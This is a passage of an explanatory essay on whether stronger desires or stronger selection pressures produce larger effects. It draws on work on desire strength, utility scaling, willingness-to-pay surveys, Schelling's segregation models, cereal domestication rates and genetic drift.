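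On this view, a stronger want has larger effects on what its owner does, other things being equal, because that is what "stronger" means. But a want may lose to a stronger one, or something may stop its owner from acting. Strength is therefore a tendency to produce action, which a want can have even when no action follows. Mele imagines a man whom lightning leaves permanently unable to attempt anything. There would still be a fact about which of his desires was strongest when the lightning struck.

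This makes strength harder to measure than the rat example suggests. Mele (2013), in *Self-control, motivational strength, and exposure therapy*, asks whether people sometimes resist a motivation for a long time while it remains their strongest and they could act on it. He compares his own theory with Chandra Sripada's, which gives a different answer. Suppose a man sits next to a packet of cigarettes for an hour and doesn't light one. If people always do what they are most strongly motivated to do, his motivation to abstain must have been stronger than his motivation to smoke. That makes his wants easy to rank, but the rule would fit whatever he did. If people can resist their strongest motivation, we can't tell from his abstinence which motivation was stronger.

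*On Strength of Desires* proposes that the strength of a desire is its power to influence attention. One argument is that a strong desire can have no power over action because a belief, repression or a physical obstacle blocks it. (The paper also rejects the idea that desires are dispositions towards pleasure, partly because of research that separates "wanting" from "liking".) Burdman describes a similar case, in which a woman badly wants a war to end but is sure that nothing she does will make any difference. She doesn't try to stop it, but she keeps thinking about it, and news of the war always catches her eye.

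A defender of the orthodox view can answer that she would act if she thought it would help, so her desire could move her to act but her belief prevents it. This seems right about the war, but less convincing about a mathematician who wants a proposition to be true, since nobody could make it true. Attention also has problems as a measure. An annoying tune can hold someone's attention all day without her wanting to hear it, and the father who saves every month hardly thinks about it.

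Burdman concludes that desires can be strong in several ways, and that no single one of them is what strength really is. Besides how intensely we feel a desire and how much it motivates us, he includes how much getting the desired thing shapes what we learn, how long the desire lasts and how often it comes back. He thinks frequency is especially important in addiction, because people can typically resist each craving but the cravings keep returning.

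A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a man trying to give up smoking has 20 cravings a day and gives in to each with a probability of only 2%. If the cravings are independent, his chance of getting through a day without smoking is

0.98²⁰ = 0.67

and his chance of getting through a week is 0.98¹⁴⁰, or about 0.06. Someone with one craving a day, each just as strong as his, would have an 87% chance of getting through the week. So two people can have equally strong urges at each moment and still behave very differently, because one of them has the urge more often.

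### Whether a want has a size at all

Perhaps we can only say how strong a want is compared with other wants. This idea comes from attempts to measure wants by the choices people make. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) discusses Frank Ramsey's 1926 method for measuring degrees of belief and desire, which relies on gambles. Ramsey couldn't assume that people agree about the odds, so he started with an event that a person doesn't care about in itself and considers as likely as not, such as a coin landing heads.

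To see how gambles can measure desire, suppose that we already know the odds the woman believes in. She likes chocolate best, then an apple, then nothing. We offer her either an apple for certain or a ticket with some chance of winning the chocolate, and find that she is indifferent when the chance is 40%. We can then assign a utility of 0 to nothing, 10 to the chocolate and 4 to the apple, because

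0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4

But other numbers would do just as well. If we multiply each utility by 5 and add 100, nothing gets 100, the apple 120 and the chocolate 150. The ticket is now worth 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 100 = 120, which is still the same as the apple. In general, for any utility *u* and any numbers *a* and *b* with *a* above zero, the average value of a gamble obeys

E[au + b] = aE[u] + b

so whichever option was better on the old scale is better on the new one. The woman makes exactly the same choices. Nothing in her behaviour could tell us whether she wants the chocolate with a strength of 10 or 150.

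Ratios of differences don't depend on the scale. The apple is 4/10 of the way from nothing to the chocolate on the first scale and 20/50 of the way on the second, and both are 0.4. So we can say that she prefers an apple to nothing 0.4 times as strongly as she prefers chocolate to nothing. We can't say how strongly she wants chocolate without mentioning something else she might have instead. (For the same reason, multiplying the mouse's utilities by ten left its score for goal-directedness unchanged in an earlier section.)

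Real people's wants aren't this precise. Ramsey didn't work out his theory in detail, because he thought this would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two". Someone may be unable to choose between two careers, and still be unable to after one employer adds £50 to the salary. If she had wanted both equally, the extra £50 should have made her prefer that job. So for some pairs of wants, neither is stronger and they aren't equal either.

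One objection is that choices may not reveal everything about a want. Physicists discovered an absolute zero, which makes it meaningful to say that one gas has twice the temperature of another. If we had only Celsius and Fahrenheit, which put zero at different temperatures, we might have concluded that "twice as hot" never means anything. Neuroscientists might find something like absolute zero for wants, or felt intensity might provide a scale of its own. Until someone establishes such a scale, we can use a person's choices to compare her wants with one another, but we need a further assumption to compare them with anyone else's.

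### Equal wants and unequal wealth

Money makes it easy to separate the push that a want gives to action from the effect of the outcome. Suppose that one woman has $10,000, another has $1 billion, and each wants to protect a wood near her home. Each has a utility equal to the natural logarithm of her wealth, plus 0.01 if she succeeds. With logarithmic utility, losing 1% of your wealth costs you the same amount of utility however rich you are. The most that each woman will pay, P, leaves her exactly as well off as before, so if her wealth is W,

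log(W − P) + 0.01 = log W

P = W(1 − e^(−0.01)) ≈ 0.00995W

Each woman therefore pays just under 1% of her wealth. This is about $100 for the first and about $10 million for the second.

Both give up the same amount of utility, so on this scale their wants are equally strong. But the second person can spend 100,000 times as much, which might save a whole forest, while the first person's $100 might pay for a few metres of fence.

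Wanting the wood more would still increase what the first woman pays. If her value rises from 0.01 to 0.02, she will pay about $198 instead of $100. When the value is small, the payment is roughly the value multiplied by the person's wealth, so doubling either one roughly doubles the payment. But even if she wanted the wood enough to give up everything she had, she would spend only a thousandth of what the billionaire spends on a mild wish.

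To say that the two women want their woods equally, we have to assume that 0.01 means the same for both. In other words, doubling their wealth, which adds log 2, or about 0.69, would have to matter equally to each. Their choices can't confirm this. If we multiply all of the billionaire's utilities by 100, she values the wood at 1 and a doubling of her wealth at 69, and she still pays $10 million. On that scale, she wants her wood 100 times as much as the other woman does. We could instead compare the dollars they offer, but then the billionaire's want would be 100,000 times as strong, which is hard to accept when she will barely notice the money.

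The logarithm is only a convenient approximation. It implies that someone with ten times the wealth will pay ten times as much. In *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay*, Drupp, Turk and colleagues combined many surveys to estimate how much more people would pay for what ecosystems provide as their incomes rise. An early version of their analysis put the elasticity at about 0.8, so people with ten times the income would pay about six times as much. Richer people would then pay a smaller share of their income, but still far more money.

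The amount someone spends to get what they want also doesn't measure how much getting it changes the world. Someone may pay $10 million for a painting that moves from one wall to another. A man dying of thirst wants water more than almost anything, but drinking it may change little outside his own body. And an official who slightly prefers to clear her desk before lunch may sign a permit that leads to a valley being flooded.

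In these cases the size of the effect depends mostly on the situation, but strength may still matter on average. If strength and leverage were unrelated, people with stronger wants would tend to have larger effects, because they would try harder with whatever means they had. But if strength varied tenfold and leverage varied 100,000-fold, knowing how strongly someone wanted something would give us little help in predicting how large an effect they would have.

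### Mild preferences and strong separation

Effects can also be large because many people's choices interact. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Thomas Schelling studied how individuals' choices about where to live can separate them by colour. He used simple models that he could work through by hand, with stars and zeros for the two groups.

In one of them, 70 individuals, each a star or a zero, stand in a line in random order. Each is content if at least half of its eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, are of its own kind. Those who are discontented move to the nearest place where they would be content. At the start, 26 are discontented. After two rounds of moves everyone is content, and the line has sorted itself into six blocks averaging about 12 members. Overall, 81.5% of neighbours are now of the same kind. Nobody needed this much separation, since a line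 of alternating stars and zeros would also have satisfied everyone.

Schelling got similar results on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, with 138 pieces, each a zero or a star, and the other squares empty. Each piece again wanted at least half of its neighbours to be like itself. In the random starting position, 53% of the zeros' neighbours were zeros and 46% of the stars' neighbours were stars. Once all the pieces were content, the figures were about five-sixths and four-fifths. The share of pieces with no neighbour of the other kind rose from about 10% to about 40%. When he moved the pieces in a different order, the separation was even greater.

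The preferences still matter, because a modest change in what everyone demands can greatly change the result. When Schelling lowered the demand from one-half to about one-third, the groups separated only slightly, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for each unlike one, compared with more than four at one-half. He gives three reasons for the steep rise. With a higher demand, more individuals are discontented at the start, each one that moves joins a larger group of its own kind, and each move unsettles more of the others.

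An individual's own demands have less influence on what it gets. In one run, Schelling made the stars nearly twice as demanding as the zeros, but the stars ended up with 2.5 like neighbours for each unlike one and the zeros with 2. The gap is small because whenever a star has a zero for a neighbour, that zero also has a star for a neighbour. The zeros therefore got much of the separation that the stars demanded.

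Groups can also separate without disliking each other. In another run, each piece represented someone who wanted three neighbours of the same kind in the eight surrounding squares and didn't care who the others were. Just over 75% of neighbours were still of the same kind. Schelling warns that we usually can't infer people's motives from the pattern they produce together. He compares this with evolution, in which small creatures that mate and look for food would be amazed to learn that they were separating into species.

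A demand for half is mild in the amount demanded, but the model leaves out how strongly anyone wants it. Moving costs nothing, so someone who would slightly prefer not to be in a minority moves just as readily as someone who can't bear it. If moving were expensive, people with a weak preference might stay, and the neighbourhood might remain mixed. The model therefore shows that small demands can have large effects when people act on them, which isn't quite the same as showing that weak wants can.

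Later researchers have confirmed the basic pattern. American Scientist's *The Math of Segregation* describes families who would be happy with an even mixture but end up with about 80% of their neighbours being of their own race. It also reports that two groups of computer scientists have proved results about a version of the model that researchers had explored mostly by simulation. But the model doesn't explain how American cities became segregated, because Schelling deliberately left out organised discrimination and differences in income. *The Schelling Model* (2012) says that the model has nothing to do with the origins of racial segregation as Americans actually practised it.

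### Whether people want larger outcomes more

A well-known survey about birds suggests that people often don't want something more strongly when more is at stake. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked shoppers at two malls about migrating waterfowl that die after landing on ponds of waste oil. Covering the ponds with wire nets would save the birds, but people would have to pay higher prices. One group read that the nets would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. Each person saw only one number and wrote down the most their household would pay.

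| Birds saved | Usable answers | Average offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The average offer per bird was 4 cents in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the last.

The oil company Exxon paid for the research after its tanker, the *Exxon Valdez*, ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Exxon expected the authorities to claim damages using this kind of survey, known as contingent valuation, so it had an interest in showing that such surveys were unreliable. The researchers say Exxon didn't influence how they carried out the work, and William Desvousges recalls that he had expected the survey to pass what seemed a simple test.

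The results don't rule out a modest response to the number of birds. The answers varied widely, with standard deviations of $187 in the first group and $166 in the last, so the $8 difference between these groups has a standard error of about $15. The true difference could plausibly be from about −$21 to $37. People might therefore have been willing to pay almost 50% more for 100 times as many birds, but clearly nowhere near 100 times as much.

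Nobody should expect offers to rise in proportion to the number of birds. A household with an income of $40,000 that offered $80 for 2,000 birds would have to offer $8,000 for 200,000 if it paid the same for each bird. Desvousges and colleagues used a formula like the one for the two women and their woods, with income in place of wealth. It implies that if the household's value for the birds rose 100-fold, its offer would rise to about $7,250, still far more than most people would pay. A limited budget can explain why people don't offer thousands of dollars, but it can't explain why they don't even double their offer to $160.

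*Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) collects 13 explanations for results like these. One is that each extra unit adds less value than the one before. In a survey about giant pandas, people would pay $0.72 per hectare for the first five hectares of habitat, but almost nothing for an extra hectare once there were 200. Another is that people doubt that a large programme will work, so they pay less for it. A third, which Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch proposed in 1992, is that people are buying moral satisfaction, or a "warm glow". Someone who pays $25 to feel that she has helped may get the same feeling from helping 2,000 birds as from helping 200,000.

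Later studies have found that the amount people say they would pay to prevent harm can depend on its scale. Lopes and Kipperberg asked Norwegians what they would pay to prevent an oil spill in the Arctic. The average was 1,086 kroner for a small spill and 1,869 for a very large one, or 72% more. In the initial analysis, this was the only significant difference among the four sizes of spill. The amounts varied more clearly with size once the researchers accounted for how likely people thought the measures were to work and excluded some respondents based on their answers to follow-up questions.

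The wider record is mixed. Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017), in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, found that 49% of studies from 1987 to 2001 failed a test of whether people would pay more for more, and that 59% of those from 2001 to 2016 did. Passing often meant little. For 21 studies, they could calculate an elasticity, which is the percentage by which payments rise when the size of the benefit rises by 1%. Nine of these were below 0.1. At 0.1, saving 100 times as many birds would raise the payment by only about 58%. Just three were above 0.5, where the payment would rise more than tenfold. (For the averages in the original bird study, the figure is about 0.02.)

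Whether a study passes also depends on how researchers analyse it. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, reanalysed surveys in which people said yes or no to a given price. They ran 52 tests for differences between groups, nine of them about the scale of a policy. At the same level of confidence, one method of estimating what people would pay found a difference in 73% of the tests, while another found one in 35%. So a failed test may mean that people don't care about scale, or that the survey collected too little information to show that they do.

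Asking each person about several sizes can also help. Whitehead and colleagues describe a 2020 study that found sensitivity to scale with a series of questions but not with single questions. People who see only one number may not know whether 2,000 dead birds is a lot, and seeing several lets them compare. They may also raise their offers just to avoid looking inconsistent.

We also don't know what people in the bird survey wanted. Perhaps shoppers wanted to pay their fair share towards protecting wildlife, and $25 seemed fair however many birds there were. The three groups would then have wanted much the same thing and had no reason to pay different amounts. We could learn more by offering shoppers a choice between two $25 programmes, one that saves 2,000 birds and one that saves 200,000. If they chose the second, we would know that they cared about the number, even though it hadn't changed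 how much they would pay.

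## Whether stronger selection has larger effects

If selection had wants, the natural measure of their strength would be selection pressure, which biologists express as the selection coefficient, *s*. In the cherry wood, sweet trees with an *s* of 0.1 replaced plain ones in about a hundred generations. With a smaller *s*, the replacement would have taken longer, but the wood would have ended up with the same sweet cherries.

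### Pressure and speed

The arithmetic is simplest in a self-fertilising annual such as wheat, because each plant breeds almost true and each generation takes a year. If a fraction *p* of the plants carry a variant, the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) multiply by (1 + *s*) every generation. At 1% the odds are 1 to 99, and at 99% they are 99 to 1, so they have to grow 99 × 99 = 9,801 times. The number of generations this takes is

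t = ln 9,801 / ln(1 + s) = 9.19 / ln(1 + s)

Whether the selection coefficient (*s*) is 0.003 or 0.05, the variant ends up in 99% of the plants, but this takes about 3,070 years at 0.003 and about 190 years at 0.05.

The difference matters if time is short. After 190 years, the weakly favoured variant has risen only from 1% to about 1.8%. If the villagers then abandon their fields, stronger selection will have had a far larger effect. Given enough time, though, the strength of selection affects when the change happens much more than how big it is.

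### Selection for grain that stays on the ear

In *Geographic mosaics and changing rates of cereal domestication*, Allaby, Stevens and colleagues (2017) estimated how strongly early cultivation favoured cereals that hold their grain. They took counts of brittle and tough remains from pairs of archaeological sites, simulated the years between each pair, and looked for the strength of selection, *s*, that would turn the older site's proportion of tough remains into the younger site's.

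The process took roughly 4,000 years and no known site covers all of it, so the researchers linked sites into chains. Where several links were possible, they preferred those that required weak selection and slow movement between sites.

They assumed that the plants fertilise themselves 98% of the time, and that a plant has a tough ear only if both its copies of a gene are the tough version. With so much self-fertilisation, the proportion of ears that are tough is close to the proportion of gene copies that are the tough version. If 15% of the ears are tough, about 15.5% of the gene copies are the tough version. If the plants mated at random, the figure would be 39%, because most of the tough copies would be in plants with brittle ears.

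| Crop | Weaker selection | Stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | about 0.001 before 5500 BC | about 0.0033 around 4750 BC |
| Barley | below 0.002 in the early ninth millennium BC | above 0.003 by the late ninth millennium, and above 0.005 in the northern Levant |
| Emmer | about 0.001 around 8000 BC | perhaps above 0.004 in the seventh millennium BC |
| Einkorn | about 0.001 until 8250 BC | about 0.003 after 8000 BC |

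Even when selection on rice was strongest, plants that held their grain left only about 1,003 offspring for every 1,000 from plants that shed it, a difference too small for any farmer to notice.

The preference for links with weak selection probably makes the estimates somewhat too low. But we can check the rice figures roughly without chains. The share of rice that held its grain rose from under 15% in about 5700 BC to 46.7% a thousand years later. The odds grew about fivefold, which requires an average *s* of about 0.0016. The wheat figures are less certain because they come from only 672 identifiable pieces of emmer and 504 of einkorn. Peleg and colleagues also doubt that we can infer the pace of selection in wheat from such counts at all.

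Harvesting can favour tough ears much more strongly than this. In the earlier example of a late harvest with sickles, the tough plants roughly doubled their share in a single year, which is an *s* of about 1. At that rate, they would go from 1% to 99% in about 13 years. Allaby and colleagues suggest that early people harvested in various ways, some of which favoured tough ears less. Selection grew stronger in the northern Levant as certain kinds of sickle became more common, but it doesn't seem to have done so in the southern Levant. An average over centuries may also hide decades of strong selection if people later fetched new seed from wild stands.

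This weak selection helped to change human life enormously. Allaby and colleagues point out that farming based on domesticated species supported every urban civilisation in history. We can't credit all of that to tough ears, because people cultivated wild cereals before the ears changed, and many other traits changed too. But a higher *s* doesn't seem to mean larger consequences, since barley has the highest of these estimates and rice feeds far more people today.

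Weak selection can also go on for a very long time before its results are visible. At an *s* of 0.001, a variant takes about 6,900 years to go from one plant in 100,000 to one in 100. Allaby and colleagues calculated backwards in this way to date the start of selection on barley in the southern Levant to around 20,000 BC, long before farming. They suggest that people may have started it just by gathering wild grasses. The date is very uncertain because it assumes that selection stayed equally strong through thousands of years for which they have no counts.

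### Strong pressure that changes nothing

For traits that vary by degrees, such as height or flowering date, biologists often use the breeder's equation,

R = h²S

Here S, the selection differential, is the difference between the parents' average for a trait, weighted by each parent's number of offspring, and the average for the whole population. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation due to the summed effects of genes. R, the response, is how far the average moves in the next generation.

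In the cherry wood where late frosts became more common, the trees at first flowered four units, or 12 days, too early. The average parent flowered 0.4 units later than the average tree, so S was 0.4. Half of the variation was heritable (h² = 0.5), so the response was 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 units. Now suppose the trees differ only because of soil and shade. The frosts destroy just as much blossom and S is still 0.4, but h² is zero, so the next generation flowers no later than the last. *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* derives the same result for any trait without genetic variation.

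The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen found this in real beans. He worked with pure lines, each descended from a single self-fertilising plant. According to the online teaching site LON-CAPA, he sowed the lightest and heaviest beans from these lines for several generations, but the average weight didn't change. Beans within a line differed because of things like where their pod grew on the plant, which affected how much nourishment they received. Johannsen selected deliberately and consistently, but the differences within a line weren't heritable.

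The breeder's equation usually predicts the response well in experiments and on farms, but wild populations are harder to predict, according to *Using genomic prediction to detect microevolutionary change of a quantitative trait*. *Bigger Is Fitter?* (Bonnet, Wandeler and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from ten years of data on alpine snow voles, which weigh about 42 grams as adults. Heavier voles survived better and had more young. The selection differential was 0.86 grams and the heritability was 0.21, so the researchers predicted that the voles would evolve to be about 0.17 grams heavier each year.

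The voles' average weight hardly changed, and their genetic tendency to be heavy declined. Good conditions, such as plenty of food, had probably made some voles both heavy and successful, but their young didn't inherit those conditions. Meanwhile, voles with genes for a small adult size seem to have survived their first winter more often, perhaps because they finished growing before the snow came. Bonnet and colleagues say this last explanation is partly speculative. But the voles show that a large S needn't mean that anything is pushing the population in the direction S indicates. Anyone who concluded from S that evolution wanted heavier voles would have been wrong even about the direction of the genetic change.

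### Change by luck

Populations can also change a great deal without selection. Suppose one household in a village grows wheat with red husks and everyone else grows wheat with white ones. The colour doesn't affect how well the plants grow. A flood ruins every store of seed except that household's, so the next spring the whole village sows red wheat. The red variant has gone from a small minority to 100% in a year, even though *s* was zero.

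Biologists call such random changes genetic drift. It usually works more gradually, because some plants happen to leave more offspring than others. In the early 1920s, two Dutch biologists, Arend and Anna Hagedoorn, argued that chance does more than selection to reduce the variability of a species. R. A. Fisher reviewed their book harshly and calculated how fast drift works. *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* (Charlesworth, 2022) recounts that his answer was half the true rate, and that the mistake was discovered after Sewall Wright got a different result. In a randomly mating population of *n* individuals, drift removes about 1/(2*n*) of the genetic variation each generation. A population of ten loses half its variation in about 14 generations, while a population of 10,000 takes about 14,000. Fisher was therefore right that drift is slow in large populations, but it can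 change a small one quickly.

The same selection pressure can therefore matter in a large population and hardly matter in a small one. Allaby, Ware and Kistler (2018), in *A re‐evaluation of the domestication bottleneck from archaeogenomic evidence*, calculate that in self-fertilising plants, selection is no stronger than drift when the effective population size multiplied by the selection coefficient, *s*, is about 3.5. With an *s* of 0.003, this threshold is an effective population of about 1,170 plants. In an effective population of 500, selection would be weaker than drift at that *s*, but stronger than drift at an *s* of 0.05.

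Luck matters most when a variant is new. Suppose that a single plant carries a new variant with a 10% advantage. On average it leaves 1.1 surviving offspring, but the actual number varies. If it follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of chance events, the probability that the plant leaves none is

e^(−1.1) = 0.33

Any offspring it leaves run a similar risk. Charlesworth notes that a variant with this advantage has about an 80% chance of disappearing, even from a large population. By Fisher's calculation, a variant with no advantage has about a 2% chance of surviving for 100 generations, but if it does, it has about 50 carriers on average.

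In 1927, J. B. S. Haldane showed that when *s* is small, the chance that a new favourable variant takes hold is about 2*s*. An *s* of 0.003 gives a new variant a 0.6% chance, and an *s* of 0.05 a little under 10%. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* reports simulations of 250,000 individuals, repeated 200,000 times for each value of *s*. The simulations matched Haldane's rule when *s* was small, but the rule overestimated the chance when *s* was large.

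The chance also depends on how much plants differ, by luck, in their number of offspring. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a more general rule, 2*s*/ρ², where ρ² is the variance in that number. In the Poisson case, ρ² is about 1. In a village where people eat most plants' grain and sow all the grain from a few, ρ² might be 5, and the variant with an *s* of 0.003 would then have about a 0.12% chance.

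Stronger selection therefore makes a new variant more likely to spread, and makes it spread faster. But it doesn't determine which variant succeeds. For example, Charlesworth notes that different human populations have evolved resistance to malaria through different genetic changes.

### The 2,763 generations in the taste bud story

In Yudkowsky's account of the sweet tooth, the taste for sugar became universal after 2,763 generations. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* doesn't explain this oddly precise number, but *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, which Yudkowsky had posted eight days earlier, does. It gives the time for a favourable gene to spread through a population of size N as

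2 ln(N) / s

With N = 1,000,000 and *s* = 0.01, this is 2 × 13.816 / 0.01, or 2,763.

The formula is nearly the same as the one for wheat. If a gene starts with one carrier in a population of N = 1 million people and spreads until only one person lacks it, the odds of carrying it grow by a factor of about N², and the logarithm of N² is 2 ln(N). The formula divides this by *s*, which is close to ln(1 + *s*) when *s* is small. Dividing by ln(1 + *s*) is more exact and gives about 2,777 generations.

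The arithmetic is right, but the result isn't a measurement of how the sweet tooth evolved. The population of one million is an estimate for humans in hunter-gatherer times, and the 1% advantage is only an example. Mice like sweet food too, so a taste for sugar probably spread long before there were humans. Even with a 1% advantage, a new gene would have had only about a 2% chance of spreading.

We also can't infer much about how strong a craving is from how fast the taste for it spread. If liking sugar had given an advantage of 0.1% instead of 1%, the same gene would have taken about 27,600 generations to spread, but the woman at the shop could have the same taste buds and want her chocolate just as much. Conversely, a gene for a mild preference might spread quickly if the preference kept people away from a deadly plant.

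### How far pressure resembles motivation

Selection pressure is most like motivational strength in how it affects speed. A hungrier thrush will usually get to the cherries sooner, and a more strongly favoured variant will usually spread faster. Both can also be strong without having the expected effect. A paralysed man may badly want a drink but be unable to reach for it, and frost may destroy most of the early blossom in a wood without changing when the next generation flowers, because flowering dates there aren't heritable.

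But we measure the strength of the thrush's want by what the bird will give up or risk for a cherry. If a cat is sitting in the clearing, the thrush has to deal with both the food and the danger, and how hungry it is affects what it does. Selection doesn't compare gains with losses like this, though a defender of the analogy could argue that it does because *s* is a net figure. Suppose that holding its grain gives a variant wheat plant 5% more offspring, but growing a tougher ear reduces its offspring by 2%. The variant then has an advantage of about 3%, but the biologist is the one who separates the two effects and combines them. In the field, some plants just leave more offspring than others.

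A better argument for the analogy is that the total strength of selection seems to be limited. Dozens of genes probably changed during domestication, and Allaby and colleagues argue that the more genes are under selection at once, the weaker selection on each has to be. Suppose that 30 variants are spreading and their advantages multiply. If each has an *s* of 0.003, a plant with all of them leaves about 9% more offspring than a plant with none. If each has an *s* of 0.05, it leaves more than four times as many, so plants that lack most of the variants do very badly. If there are many such plants, the population may not replace itself.

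This is a real limit, but it isn't much like a shopper's $20 budget. The shopper can skip the crisps because she wants the chocolate more, while nothing in a field of wheat weakens selection on husk colour so that selection on tough ears can be stronger.

Selection also doesn't depend on how much an outcome will matter later. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* points out that no "Evolution Fairy" notices a promising gene and hands it out to everyone. The essay compares a gene's spread to Henry Ford building one car, selling it, buying the parts for 1.01 more cars, and repeating this until he had a million cars, without investors or imitators. People who expect a car company to succeed can lend it money now, but nothing comparable speeds up the spread of a gene that will be useful later.

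Suppose that two wheat variants each have an *s* of 0.003. One makes ears tough and will help to feed cities, while the other makes husks slightly better at shedding rain. Starting from 1%, each would take about 3,070 years to reach 99%, because how fast they spread depends only on how many offspring the plants leave in each generation. People often respond poorly to importance too, as the bird survey suggested, but a shopper who learns that far more birds are at stake can at least change her mind.
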